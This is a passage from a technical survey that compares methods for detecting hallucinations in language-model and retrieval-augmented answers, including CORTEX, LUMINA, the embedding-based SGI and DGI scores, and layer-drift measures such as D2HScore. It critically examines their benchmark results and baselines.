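Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on HalluRAG as well as the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Ridder and Schilling (*The HalluRAG Dataset*, 2024) built HalluRAG from Wikipedia sentences whose sources all date from after February 22, 2024, so that the answering models could not have learned the facts in training. GPT-4o wrote a question for each sentence. Each question appears once with the relevant passage and once with only unrelated text, and in the second case the model should say it cannot answer. GPT-4o also labelled each sentence of the responses, and its labels matched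 human labels on 97.8% of 274 sentences.

This design mostly prevents the models that write the answers from answering correctly from memory. But the training data of a newer model that reads the answers later, such as Qwen3-8B, may include some of the facts.

Hallucinations are easier to detect on the unanswerable questions because, as Ridder and Schilling note, a probe trained on these alone mainly has to recognise whether the model said "I don't know". Such probes were 82% to 87% accurate for Llama-2 7B and nearly 100% accurate for Mistral-7B. Probes trained on all the questions were about 60% to 75% accurate. They also transferred poorly between datasets, and those for Llama-2 7B performed close to chance when trained on HalluRAG and tested on RAGTruth, or vice versa.

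### CORTEX results for tokens

The table gives token-level average precision, then AUROC, on RAGTruth's question-answering data. The columns are the three models that Furumai and colleagues used to process the answers.

| Detector | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.389 / 0.888 | 0.418 / 0.882 | 0.403 / 0.882 |
| RAGLens | 0.427 / 0.895 | 0.458 / 0.908 | 0.424 / 0.888 |
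| CORTEX without smoothing | 0.518 / 0.910 | 0.534 / 0.916 | 0.486 / 0.899 |
| SAPLMA, smoothed | 0.491 / 0.923 | 0.508 / 0.916 | 0.497 / 0.921 |
| RAGLens, smoothed | 0.519 / 0.930 | 0.507 / 0.929 | 0.526 / 0.927 |
| CORTEX, smoothed | 0.569 / 0.927 | 0.594 / 0.937 | 0.547 / 0.924 |

The main comparison applies smoothing to CORTEX but not to the other detectors, which exaggerates its lead. When all three are smoothed, RAGLens has a slightly higher AUROC on Llama and Mistral, while CORTEX still has the highest average precision on every model, exceeding RAGLens by 0.02 to 0.09. Average precision matters more here because hallucinated tokens are rare. Even so, at an average precision of 0.59, catching most hallucinated tokens means accepting many false alarms.

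In the ablation with Qwen, average precision was 0.473 with the differences *d* alone, 0.534 with the residual added and 0.594 with smoothing. AUROC rose from 0.907 to 0.916 and then 0.937. The differences alone did better than SAPLMA but only about as well as RAGLens, and much of the final lead came from the residual. SAPLMA is the closest baseline to a control without the subtraction, but it reads an intermediate layer, while CORTEX reads the last. A fairer control would give the same classifier only the last-layer states from the run with documents.

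It is also unclear how much of the high AUROC depends on which model wrote the answer. The six models that generated the RAGTruth answers hallucinate at different rates, so a classifier could rank answers more accurately by recognising the style of an unreliable model. Furumai and colleagues do not report separate results for these six models.

On HalluRAG, CORTEX had a token-level AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 and an average precision of 0.73 to 0.77. The dataset labels only whole sentences, so Furumai and colleagues marked every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. Smoothing suits such labels particularly well. When all detectors used smoothing, RAGLens had slightly higher average precision than CORTEX on Qwen and Mistral.

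### CORTEX results for whole answers

The detectors perform much more similarly when they only have to judge whether an answer contains a hallucination, which is all many applications need. In six comparisons (three models on two datasets), RAGLens had the highest AUROC three times, CORTEX twice and SAPLMA once. On RAGTruth, CORTEX scored 0.896, 0.908 and 0.891, while RAGLens scored 0.901, 0.881 and 0.882. With 900 test answers, differences of about 0.01 could easily be due to chance. CORTEX had the highest average precision in four of the six comparisons, but in two of those its lead was less than 0.001.

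CORTEX is at a disadvantage here because it trains only on token labels, whereas the other two train on labels for whole answers. Taking the highest token score is also crude, because one false alarm is enough to flag a good answer, and a long answer has more tokens that can cause one.

### LUMINA: real documents against random ones

LUMINA, the detector that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes a similar comparison without training. Its context score, as described earlier, is the change in the next-word prediction when random documents replace the retrieved ones. The measure of distance between the two predictions is the maximum mean discrepancy. With the similarity function that Yeh and colleagues chose, it simplifies to:

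context score = ½ |*e*(real) − *e*(random)|²

Each *e* is an average of the word vectors in the model's vocabulary, scaled to length one and weighted by the predicted probabilities. If the model gives "James" a probability of 1 with the real documents and "Tim" a probability of 1 with the random ones, and the two word vectors are at right angles, the score is 1. If it gives "James" a probability of 1 both times, the score is 0.

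The second part of LUMINA is meant to measure the use of stored knowledge. It applies the logit lens to every layer *l* below the last and asks how late the model settles on its final choice:

processing rate = Σ *l* (1 − min(*p*(*l*)/*p*(final), 1)) / Σ (*l*/*H*(*l*))

Here *p*(*l*) is the probability that layer *l* gives to the word the model finally ranks first, and *H*(*l*) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of that layer's prediction. The processing rate is high when late layers have not yet reached the final choice, and lower when the intermediate predictions are confident. A token's suspicion score is half its processing rate minus half its context score, and the answer's score is the average over its tokens.

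Yeh and colleagues tested the processing rate the same way as the context score. On four models, it was higher without documents than with them, and higher for business descriptions than for summaries, as they expected. Passing these tests is again only a minimum requirement, since a score that only reflects how hard the next word is to predict could also pass them.

The AUROCs are competitive with SAPLMA, even though SAPLMA learns from labels:

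| Model | RAGTruth: LUMINA | RAGTruth: SAPLMA | HalluRAG: LUMINA | HalluRAG: SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.765 | 0.651 | 0.915 | 0.881 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.857 | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.893 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.807 | 0.990 | 0.967 |

On Llama-3 8B, which appears only in the RAGTruth test, LUMINA scored 0.745, about the same as ReDeEP. Published SAPLMA results on RAGTruth vary widely between studies, so the SAPLMA column is only a rough benchmark.

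The strong HalluRAG results rest on very few hallucinated answers. Yeh and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply 79 test answers for each of the three models, with 20, 12 and 10 hallucinated respectively. They used only the answerable questions, so their results are not comparable with those of CORTEX, which include the unanswerable ones.

Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 100 of LUMINA's errors on RAGTruth by cause. It attributed 32% of the false alarms to wrong labels and 24% to poor documents. It attributed 64% of the missed hallucinations to the low scores that summaries generally receive. A summary can be mostly faithful but contain one false detail, and averaging over all tokens dilutes the effect of that detail on the score. CORTEX avoids this by scoring each token individually.

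LUMINA's formula can also miss answers that contradict the documents. To allow for random sampling, it multiplies the processing rate by the probability of the written word divided by that of the top-ranked word. Suppose the documents give the year 1998 and the answer says 1989. The documents strongly affect the prediction, so the context score is high. The model assigns "1989" a low probability, so the adjusted processing rate is close to zero. The wrong year therefore gets a very low suspicion score. This should seldom happen when a model scores its own answer, because it rarely writes words to which it assigns a low probability, but it could happen more often when it scores another model's answer.

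### Reading one model's answer with another model

CORTEX usually scores answers that a different model wrote, and Furumai and colleagues treat every answer as if it came from a closed model. The score can therefore reflect only how the finished answer relates to the evidence, as with *InterpDetect*.

In the earlier example about the film *Six Shooter*, one model might take the answer "Short" from the retrieved triples and another might recall it from training. CORTEX would give both answers the same score because it would process the same question, evidence and answer. It therefore cannot measure whether the writer relied on the evidence. Its results also do not show that the writer's hidden states drifted when it hallucinated, because CORTEX measures drift in the reader. Even if the same model did both jobs, it would not have done the run without documents when it wrote the answer.

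Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested this approach on a larger scale. They ran answers from the six RAGTruth models, including GPT-4, through seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. From each run they extracted about 500 to 2,100 numbers, such as the attention each head gave to the source and the length of the hidden states at each layer, and trained a combination of classifiers on them.

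The best version of the detector for each reader had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 on RAGTruth, and the smallest model did about as well as the larger ones. Singh and colleagues also report results for each writer separately for their two best readers, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.85, so recognising the writer cannot explain the result. Recognising the task could still explain part of it, because these figures combine all three tasks. For Llama-2 13B, the detector reached 0.83 to 0.84, while knowing only the task would give about 0.79.

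Besides the reader's internal activity, the classifiers' inputs include the word overlap between answer and source, the answer's relative length, and the output of HHEM-2.1, a separate model that detects unsupported text. Testing the classifiers without these additional features would show how much the hidden states and attention contribute. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection the classifiers had not seen in training, AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.77, and balanced accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points below that of MiniCheck, a specialised text classifier. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to cutting source documents to 1,200 characters in training. This can also remove the evidence the reader needs to check a claim.

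With LUMINA, Yeh and colleagues found no consistent advantage in using a model's own hidden states to detect hallucinations in its answers. Llama-2 7B did at least as well as Llama-3 8B at detecting hallucinations in Llama-3 8B's answers. This suggests that the scores mostly use information available to any capable model that processes the answer, although it does not rule out that a model's hidden states hold special information about its own mistakes that LUMINA misses.

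In contrast, *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) builds the detector into the model that generates the answers. It attaches a classifier to a middle layer and trains it together with the model, so that the model learns to write good answers and to separate hallucinated from supported tokens in its hidden states. Ridder and colleagues published it in April 2026, before Furumai and colleagues described CORTEX as the first token-level method designed specifically for RAG. With Qwen3-4B, RAGognizer's token AUROC was 0.927.

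For Llama-2 7B, the joint training raised the middle-layer AUROC for separating the two kinds of token from 0.789 to 0.896. It also reduced the share of hallucinated responses from 57% to 13% on a dataset where half the questions have no answer in the documents. The detector reads the states that produce the answer, but the joint training changed those states, so the detector's accuracy does not show how clearly the original model represented its own errors.

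## Grounding scores from a separate text-embedding model

CORTEX and LUMINA can score another model's answer, but they need access to the internals of the language model that processes it. A simpler approach uses a text-embedding model, or encoder, which turns a whole text into a single vector. Developers train encoders so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. One can then embed the question, the evidence and the answer separately and compare the angles between the three vectors. This takes little compute and works on answers from closed models.

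### The Semantic Grounding Index

Marín (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, divides one angle by another:

SGI = angle(answer, question) / angle(answer, evidence)

Each angle is the inverse cosine of a cosine similarity. A Semantic Grounding Index (SGI) above 1 means the answer is closer to the evidence than to the question. Marín expects that models will adopt the vocabulary and concepts of the evidence if they use it, and that their answers will stay near the question if they ignore it. He calls the latter pattern "semantic laziness".

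Suppose two answers to the same question have these angles:

| | Angle to question | Angle to evidence | SGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 72° | 60° | 1.2 |
| Second answer | 54° | 60° | 0.9 |

Both answers are equally far from the evidence, and the question alone makes the first look grounded and the second look suspicious.

SGI measures how close finished texts are in topic and wording. Like CORTEX, it cannot show whether the model took its answer from the evidence or from memory.

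Marín also derives limits on SGI from the triangle inequality (no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined). If the question and evidence are 20° apart and the answer is 60° from the evidence, the answer must be between 40° and 80° from the question, so SGI must be between 0.67 and 1.33. If the question and evidence are 80° apart, SGI can range from 0.33 to 2.33. Marín therefore predicts that SGI will work better when the question and evidence are far apart. This doesn't quite follow, because a wider range allows bigger differences in SGI without implying that good answers will score higher.

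### Results on HaluEval

The main test used 5,000 items from the question-answering part of *HaluEval* (2023). Each question comes with a short passage, a correct answer and a wrong answer. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers under instructions to make them plausible but false, such as "U.S. Highway 70" when the correct answer is "U.S. Highway 60".

The table gives the average SGI for each group, then the effect size (*d*) and AUROC. The last two columns show the effect size for each angle alone.

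| Encoder | SGI, correct | SGI, hallucinated | *d* | AUROC | *d*, angle to question | *d*, angle to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpnet | 1.142 | 0.921 | 0.92 | 0.776 | 1.50 | 0.43 |
| MiniLM | 1.203 | 0.856 | 1.28 | 0.824 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| bge | 1.231 | 0.948 | 1.27 | 0.823 | 1.48 | 0.41 |
| e5 | 1.138 | 0.912 | 1.03 | 0.794 | 1.39 | 0.45 |
| gte | 1.224 | 0.927 | 1.13 | 0.811 | 1.44 | 0.40 |

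These are large effects, and the encoders mostly give high scores to the same answers (average correlation 0.85). As predicted, the effect also grew with the angle between question and evidence. In the third of items with the smallest angle, *d* was 0.61, compared with 0.90 in the middle third and 1.27 in the top third.

However, the last two columns undermine the interpretation of SGI as a grounding score. The angle to the question alone separates the groups better than SGI does on every encoder, so dividing by the angle to the evidence made the score worse at separating them. If both columns use the same sign convention, correct answers were slightly farther from the evidence than hallucinated ones. Wording could explain this, since *The Illusion of Progress* reports that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer.

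The encoder also receives each answer without its question, which is a problem for short answers. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026), which compares several sampled answers, puts the question before each one because a name or number alone carries little information. Doing the same for SGI would move every answer's embedding closer to the question's and change what the index measures.

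A high SGI does not rule out hallucination. Almost all of the lowest-scoring tenth of answers were hallucinated, but so were about 65% of the highest-scoring tenth. Marín describes a steady decline in the hallucination rate between these two groups, which implies that well over half the sample was hallucinated.

Marín's software, Groundlens, presents the index as a way to choose which answers a person should review first. It labels scores above 1.20 as strong engagement with the evidence and scores below 0.95 as weak. Correct HaluEval answers averaged 1.19 across the five encoders, just below the cutoff for strong engagement.

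### The Directional Grounding Index

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, adds a score that needs no evidence. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and Marín has since revised it. The Directional Grounding Index (DGI) measures whether the step from question to answer points in the usual direction:

1. Scale the question and answer vectors to length one, subtract the question from the answer, and scale the difference to length one.
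2. Do the same for a set of verified question–answer pairs, average the results, and scale the average to length one.
3. Take the dot product of the two vectors, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

Suppose the question is at (1, 0) and the verified pairs give the direction (0, 1). An answer at (0.8, 0.6) has a DGI of 0.95, and one at (0.8, −0.6) has a DGI of −0.95, although both are equally close to the question.

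DGI measures whether an answer relates to its question the way verified answers relate to theirs. Despite its name, it cannot measure grounding in retrieved evidence, because the calculation does not include the evidence.

DGI had an AUROC of 0.958 on 142 false answers that people wrote for the study, covering finance, medicine and law. An entailment model, which processes two texts together and predicts whether the first supports the second, had an AUROC of 0.611, but Marín gave it only the question and the answer, with no evidence to check the answer against.

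DGI did much worse on three datasets that other researchers had labelled. Its AUROC was 0.695 on ExpertQA, 0.648 on FELM and 0.581 on WikiBio, and the WikiBio result could easily be due to chance. The entailment model scored 0.712 on WikiBio but was no better than guessing on ExpertQA. The reference direction also has to suit the material. On HaluEval, a direction learned from dialogues gave an AUROC of 0.38 on question answering, which is worse than guessing.

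### Which errors the geometry separates

Marín divides hallucinations into three types by where the answer falls relative to the question, the evidence and plausible answers. The examples come from Groundlens.

| Type | Example | Suggested score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | The model answers from memory and ignores the retrieved document | SGI |
| Confabulation | Asked about CRISPR gene editing, the model describes a way to correct protein folding | DGI |
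| Factual error in the right frame | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | None |

The evidence for the last row comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions with true and false answers on the same topic. For example, a true answer might explain the seasons by axial tilt and a false one by distance from the Sun. The first SGI study reports an AUROC of 0.478, apparently using only the angle to the question. DGI reached 0.535 when Marín kept the test questions out of the reference set. A classifier trained on the raw embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers are longer and more hedged.

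The taxonomy is a sensible warning about what embeddings miss, but the experiments don't establish the boundaries between its categories. Under the taxonomy, writing "U.S. Highway 70" instead of "U.S. Highway 60" is a wrong detail in the right frame, which should be undetectable. Yet the main evidence that SGI detects unfaithfulness comes from HaluEval, which includes such errors. Marín also suggests that the WikiBio result is poor because the dataset mixes confabulations with factual errors. Testing that explanation would require labeling the errors by type before computing the scores.

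A later version of the paper includes a more realistic test with 212 pairs of grounded and false answers. One person, who was not an expert in the subjects, wrote the false ones. The score is how often the grounded answer is closer to the question than the false one, and chance is 50%. Scores ranged from 69% to 78% depending on the encoder, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. The score was 57% in fields where answers follow a template, such as programming, and 88% in fields where answers describe facts or mechanisms.

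This test contradicts the first SGI study, in which hallucinated HaluEval answers were closer to the question than correct ones. In the later test, correct answers were closer in 95% of HaluEval pairs with MiniLM and 97% with mpnet, two of the encoders from the first study. The average cosine between the correct and false answers was only about 0.11 with these encoders, which is surprisingly low for two answers to the same question, so the test may have matched some answers with the wrong questions. On TruthfulQA the false answers were closer, so a user would not know whether closeness to the question suggests a correct answer or a false one.

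The March 2026 version also mistakenly lists MiniLM's original SGI results under a different encoder and gives the average of all five encoders as MiniLM's result.

### Wrong facts in nearly identical text

The main objection to embedding scores is that a wrong name or date can make an answer false while barely changing its embedding. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) gives the example of a physics abstract about charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface. One altered version changes only "magnesium" to "beryllium". Another keeps "magnesium" but rewrites the sentence to be much wordier.

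Adeola used a small encoder to test 8,327 sets of texts, each with an original, a false copy and a faithful rewrite. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the false copy and 0.827 for the faithful rewrite, and the false copy was closer in 99.6% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which put them at a disadvantage. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrite added the least length, the false copy's similarity was higher by 0.12 on average.

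Cosines of 0.992 and 0.827 correspond to angles of about 7° and 34°. If the original text is the evidence and both versions are 70° from the question, the false copy would have an SGI of nearly 10 and the faithful rewrite about 2.

Training helps only partly. Adeola trained the encoder to place faithful rewrites closer to the original than false copies, which raised its success rate from 0.4% to 29% of cases. The trained encoder also penalised texts that leave information out, a serious drawback for checking RAG answers, which normally leave out most of the evidence. After training, the correlation between source–summary cosines and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

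Even large encoders handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested whether 13 encoders placed questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" closer to "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". Average accuracy was 54%, against 50% by chance. For four-digit whole numbers, the usual form of a year, it was exactly 50%. The task is harder than checking a copied figure, because the encoder must represent "over 15%" as well as the number itself. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) points to a likely cause. In 19 of 24 encoders, similarity followed how numbers are written more closely than their values.

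Negation causes similar problems, as in the earlier example of a negated sentence with a cosine of 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes previous work in which models still handled negation poorly after extra training on negated sentences.

Embedding-based scores can detect some factual swaps, and larger encoders do better at this. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) compares true statements with versions that name the wrong entity, such as the wrong capital for a country. A score based on Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the true version higher almost every time in many settings. With a smaller encoder from the same family, the rate ranged from about 0.66 to 0.93 across settings. Part of this success may come from what the encoder learned about capitals in training. That knowledge would not help with a fact that appears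 only in the retrieved document, and it could lower the score of an answer that faithfully repeats an unusual fact from that document.

### Entailment models and model judges

An encoder compresses the evidence and the answer separately before they are compared, whereas an entailment model or a model judge reads them together and can compare "magnesium" with "beryllium" directly. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) compared these approaches on HaluEval. The judge gave a verdict, and every other method used a threshold meant to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers.

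| Method | Hallucinated answers caught | Good answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between answer and document (BGE encoder) | 94.3% | 100% |
| Cosine with a large OpenAI encoder | 94.9% | 100% |
| Two entailment models combined | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The judge was clearly the most useful, but the table overstates its lead because the judge caught far fewer hallucinations than the other methods. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, relaxing the entailment models' threshold to catch 67% of hallucinations would cut their false-alarm rate to about 19%. The 95% target is also very demanding. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would have to wrongly flag about three-quarters of good answers to meet it.

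The embedding scores do badly even with an easier target. Sinha estimates that a threshold that catches 67% of hallucinations would also flag about 78% of good answers, which is worse than flagging answers at random. These scores compare the answer with the document, so the result fits Marín's finding that the signal in HaluEval comes mostly from the question.

Sinha describes the HaluEval errors as real hallucinations, although ChatGPT wrote them deliberately. RAGTruth is a better test because its errors arose in ordinary answers. On RAGTruth, a combined score based on embeddings, entailment and word-level similarity caught 94.5% of hallucinated answers but also flagged 88% of good ones. The test included only 65 good answers, so the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be from 77% to 95%.

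In contrast, when Sinha made false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, the same combined score caught 96% of them with no false alarms. Embeddings can therefore help find answers about the wrong subject. Sinha also suggests using them as a low-compute first filter and sending only the flagged answers to a model judge. Given the RAGTruth results, this would save little, because the judge would still have to read about nine in ten answers.

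## Drift from layer to layer and wrong answers

Text-embedding scores compare finished texts and do not measure how the model produced them. Other detectors measure drift, which is how much the hidden states change from one layer to the next. Calculating drift requires no retrieved documents because each layer is compared with the one below it, not with the evidence. The two main training-free methods rely on larger changes accompanying correct answers, the opposite of what one might expect.

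### How D2HScore measures drift and spread

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, argue that a model refines its main concepts from layer to layer, so little movement suggests weak reasoning. They calculate drift in four steps:

1. In each layer *l*, average the attention weights over all heads and record how much attention the last answer token gives to each answer token.
2. Select the tokens that receive the most attention, up to a fixed percentage.
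3. Average the hidden states of the selected tokens to get *m*(*l*).
4. Average the distance between adjacent layers: drift = (|*m*(2) − *m*(1)| + … + |*m*(*L*) − *m*(*L*−1)|) / (*L* − 1)

The companion measure, spread, uses all *T* answer tokens. If *c*(*l*) is the average of their states in layer *l*, then:

spread(*l*) = (|*h*(*l*, 1) − *c*(*l*)| + … + |*h*(*l*, *T*) − *c*(*l*)|) / *T*

The final spread is the average over all layers. D2HScore rescales drift and spread to run from 0 to 1 and gives them equal weight.

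Suppose an answer has two tokens, the model has three layers, and both tokens are selected in every layer:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | (5, 3) |
| Second token | (3, 0) | (6, 4) | (5, 9) |
| Average | (2, 0) | (5, 4) | (5, 6) |
| Spread | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The average moves 5 units and then 2, so the drift is 3.5. The spread is (1 + 1 + 3)/3, or 1.67.

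Token selection can also add drift. Each token in the example moves 5 units between layers 1 and 2. If the attention weights selected only the first token in layer 1 and only the second in layer 2, the score would be the distance from (1, 0) to (6, 4), which is 6.4. The drift score therefore reflects both movement of the hidden states and changes in which tokens the last token attends to. Unlike the formula, the published pseudocode ranks tokens by the attention they receive from all tokens, which favours early tokens because more tokens can attend to them.

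### Less drift in wrong answers

The main result comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. With Llama-3.1 8B, wrong answers had less drift and less spread than right ones. Drift alone had an AUROC of 0.76, and spread alone 0.74. Ding and colleagues labelled answers by exact match, which mislabels fewer answers here than it does with names because each reference answer is a single number.

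Their tables do not include Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, so the 0.76 has no baseline for comparison. The table below gives the AUROC of the combined score for other pairings of model and dataset, with the best score from seven competing methods in brackets. TheoremQA covers university-level maths and science, MMLU tests general knowledge, and Belebele tests reading comprehension.

| Model | GSM8K | TheoremQA | MMLU | Belebele |
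|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.622 (0.614) | 0.632 (0.614) | 0.602 (0.624) | 0.722 (0.601) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | – | – | 0.697 (0.700) | 0.810 (0.779) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.745 (0.737) | 0.759 (0.714) | 0.652 (0.646) | 0.613 (0.551) |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 0.653 (0.652) | 0.668 (0.596) | 0.931 (0.927) | 0.985 (0.947) |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.742 (0.677) | 0.764 (0.518) | – | – |

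The combined score leads in 14 of the 16 pairings, but in five of those the lead is less than 0.01. On GSM8K with the distilled Llama, it barely beats the entropy of the next-word predictions. On MMLU, an older layer-based score does better with Llama-2, and a score based on output logits does better with Llama-3.1.

Ding and colleagues report AUROCs for drift ranging from 0.60 to 0.95 across four models on Belebele. Drift had a higher AUROC than spread on three of the four models. Combining drift and spread raised AUROC by at most 0.024 over the better of the two measures.

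The detectors that scored above 0.9 may partly have separated finished answers from unfinished ones. DeepSeek's distilled models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Ding and colleagues cut every output at 1,024 tokens. An output that stops before its final line fails exact match. Entropy alone reached 0.89 on MMLU and 0.93 on Belebele with the same model, which also suggests that the high scores have a simpler cause.

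Two of the published examples also pair a question with the response to a different problem. One pairs a question about a bakery bill with a calculation of when a lemon tree will pay for itself. These could be layout errors, but a similar mix-up in the data would make the labels wrong.

### Chain-of-Embedding

D2HScore builds on Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, designed to judge answers without training or labels. CoE averages the states of all answer tokens in each layer, then measures the distance and the angle between adjacent averages. One version, CoE-R, divides both by the total change from the input (layer 0) to the last layer *L*:

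CoE-R = average over layers of [distance(*l*, *l*+1)/distance(0, *L*) − angle(*l*, *l*+1)/angle(0, *L*)]

A high score predicts a correct answer. With Qwen2-7B, the hidden states for correct answers moved farther in total across the layers, relative to the distance between the first and last states, but changed direction less. Individual correct and incorrect answers must overlap on these measures, because CoE-R's AUROCs on this model were only 0.63 to 0.76, even though Wang and colleagues write that the two distributions do not overlap.

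The second version, CoE-C, represents each step as a complex number whose length is the distance and whose direction is the angle. It averages these numbers and takes the length of the average, which limits the effect of one extreme step. Across seven models, CoE-C had an average AUROC of 0.75 on maths and 0.64 to 0.65 on reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

Drift is not always related to wrong answers in the expected direction. CoE-R had an AUROC of only 0.38 on maths with Qwen1.5-7B, worse than guessing. Distance alone had an AUROC of 0.75 there, so the angle term must have run opposite to the expected direction. Ding and colleagues found a similar failure on GSM8K with the same model, where the AUROC was 0.43. Distance can fail too, and its AUROC was 0.47 on reading comprehension with Llama-2 7B.

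A fixed rule can work better than a trained probe on data the probe wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues compared CoE, a fixed rule, with ITI, a probe trained on TruthfulQA. On Llama-3 8B, ITI scored 0.83 on TruthfulQA but 0.47 on GSM8K, while CoE-C scored 0.75 and 0.71.

### HalluShift and ICR Probe

*HalluShift* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden states two layers apart, using cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. The distributions come from applying softmax to the entries of the hidden state itself, not to word predictions as the logit lens does. A small classifier combines these measures with word probabilities. Its labels come from BLEURT, a model that rates how similar an answer is to the reference.

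HalluShift had an AUROC of 0.90 on TruthfulQA with Llama-2 7B. The Wasserstein features alone gave 0.82 and the cosine features alone gave 0.81. Together they gave 0.85, and adding the word probabilities raised this to 0.90. The test set had only about 200 questions, and the main comparison has no classifier trained on the answer text alone. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of detector benchmarks, checks every AUROC above 0.85 against a text-embedding baseline, because a high score can reflect the wording of the text rather than the model's internal state.

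Training on changes in hidden states between layers may sometimes help a detector transfer to new data. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) compares the same classifier trained on these changes and on raw hidden states. The raw-state version transferred much worse to other datasets when the training questions came with a factual paragraph, but slightly better when it was trained on science questions without one.

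Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, measure the direction in which a hidden state moves rather than the distance. For each answer token and layer, they calculate how strongly the update points toward the state of each token in the context. They then use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare these values with the attention weights on the 20 most-attended tokens. They interpret a low divergence as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high one as a sign that the feed-forward layer did.

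A classifier given the average divergence for each layer had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons, while the best single layer reached 0.77 without a classifier. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention weights with equal ones, AUROC on HaluEval with Gemma-2 fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. Most of the signal therefore came from how concentrated the update was, rather than from its agreement with attention. Probes also transferred unevenly between datasets. With Llama-3 8B, a probe trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, scored 0.57 on the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA.

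The four methods make different assumptions about the direction of the effect:

| Method | Expected sign of a wrong answer | AUROC range |
|---|---|---|
| D2HScore | Less movement and less spread | 0.60–0.98 |
| CoE-C | Less movement and more turning | 0.55–0.84 |
| HalluShift | Learned from labels | 0.85–0.99 |
| ICR Probe | Learned from labels | 0.73–0.84 |

The ranges cannot be used to rank the methods because the models, datasets and labels differ. The results for the two trained classifiers also do not show whether wrong answers involved more or less movement.

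### Why layer drift and evidence drift have opposite signs

A low Semantic Alignment Score indicates drift away from the retrieved triples, and Li and colleagues found more errors among answers with low scores. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026), which extends the score to tables, uses "drift" in the same sense. In D2HScore, more drift suggests that an answer is less likely to be hallucinated. The two findings are compatible because D2HScore measures drift from one layer to the next, while the Semantic Alignment Score measures drift from the retrieved evidence.

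Suppose a state starts at (4, 0) and the evidence points along (0, 1). The next layer could move the state to any of these positions:

| New state | Distance moved | Cosine with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 5 | 0.97 |
| (4, 1) | 1 | 0.24 |
| (1, −4) | 5 | −0.97 |

If right answers usually resemble the first row and wrong answers the second, wrong answers will show less layer drift and more evidence drift. The state in the third row moves as far as the one in the first, but away from the evidence. D2HScore would reward that movement, and the Semantic Alignment Score would penalise it.

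Some evidence suggests that the direction of drift between layers distinguishes hallucinated from factual statements better than its size. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2025), the size of the changes between layers barely differed between the two kinds of statement (*d* of about 0.01), while alignment with the true answer differed greatly (*d* of about 2.9). But a deployed detector would not have the true answer to compare with.

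*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a case in which drift between layers leads to a wrong answer. The prompt mentions a river and a bank, but the model answers as if the bank were financial. Its hidden state is close to river-related concepts at layer 15 but has moved toward money and finance by layer 23. Across the study's tests, closer alignment with the meaning that fits the context was associated with fewer hallucinations (a correlation of −0.86).

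*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) treats a reversal between layers as the warning sign, flagging a layer when its change in predicted word probabilities points against the previous layer's change. Moving forward and then back adds to the total distance a hidden state travels, so D2HScore could reward reversals that this method penalises.

### Vector length, answer length and difficulty

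Distance depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction, so doubling every number in the hidden states would double both drift and spread without changing any angle. Wang and colleagues observed that the middle-layer states of wrong answers lie closer to the origin, but only in a two-dimensional projection, which may not preserve lengths. If the observation is right, shorter vectors could explain both parts of D2HScore. They could also explain the larger turns, because a step of a given size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

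CoE-R partly controls for this by dividing by the start-to-end distance, which removes any difference that affects all layers equally but not one confined to the middle layers. The score still worked in most tests with this correction. D2HScore has no such correction, and a baseline that uses only the average length of the hidden states would show how much that matters.

Answer length could lower drift through the averaging step. Suppose that between two layers, every token's state moves 3 units in a shared direction and 20 units in a random direction of its own. The random parts mostly cancel in the average, which for *T* tokens moves about:

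√(3² + 20²/*T*)

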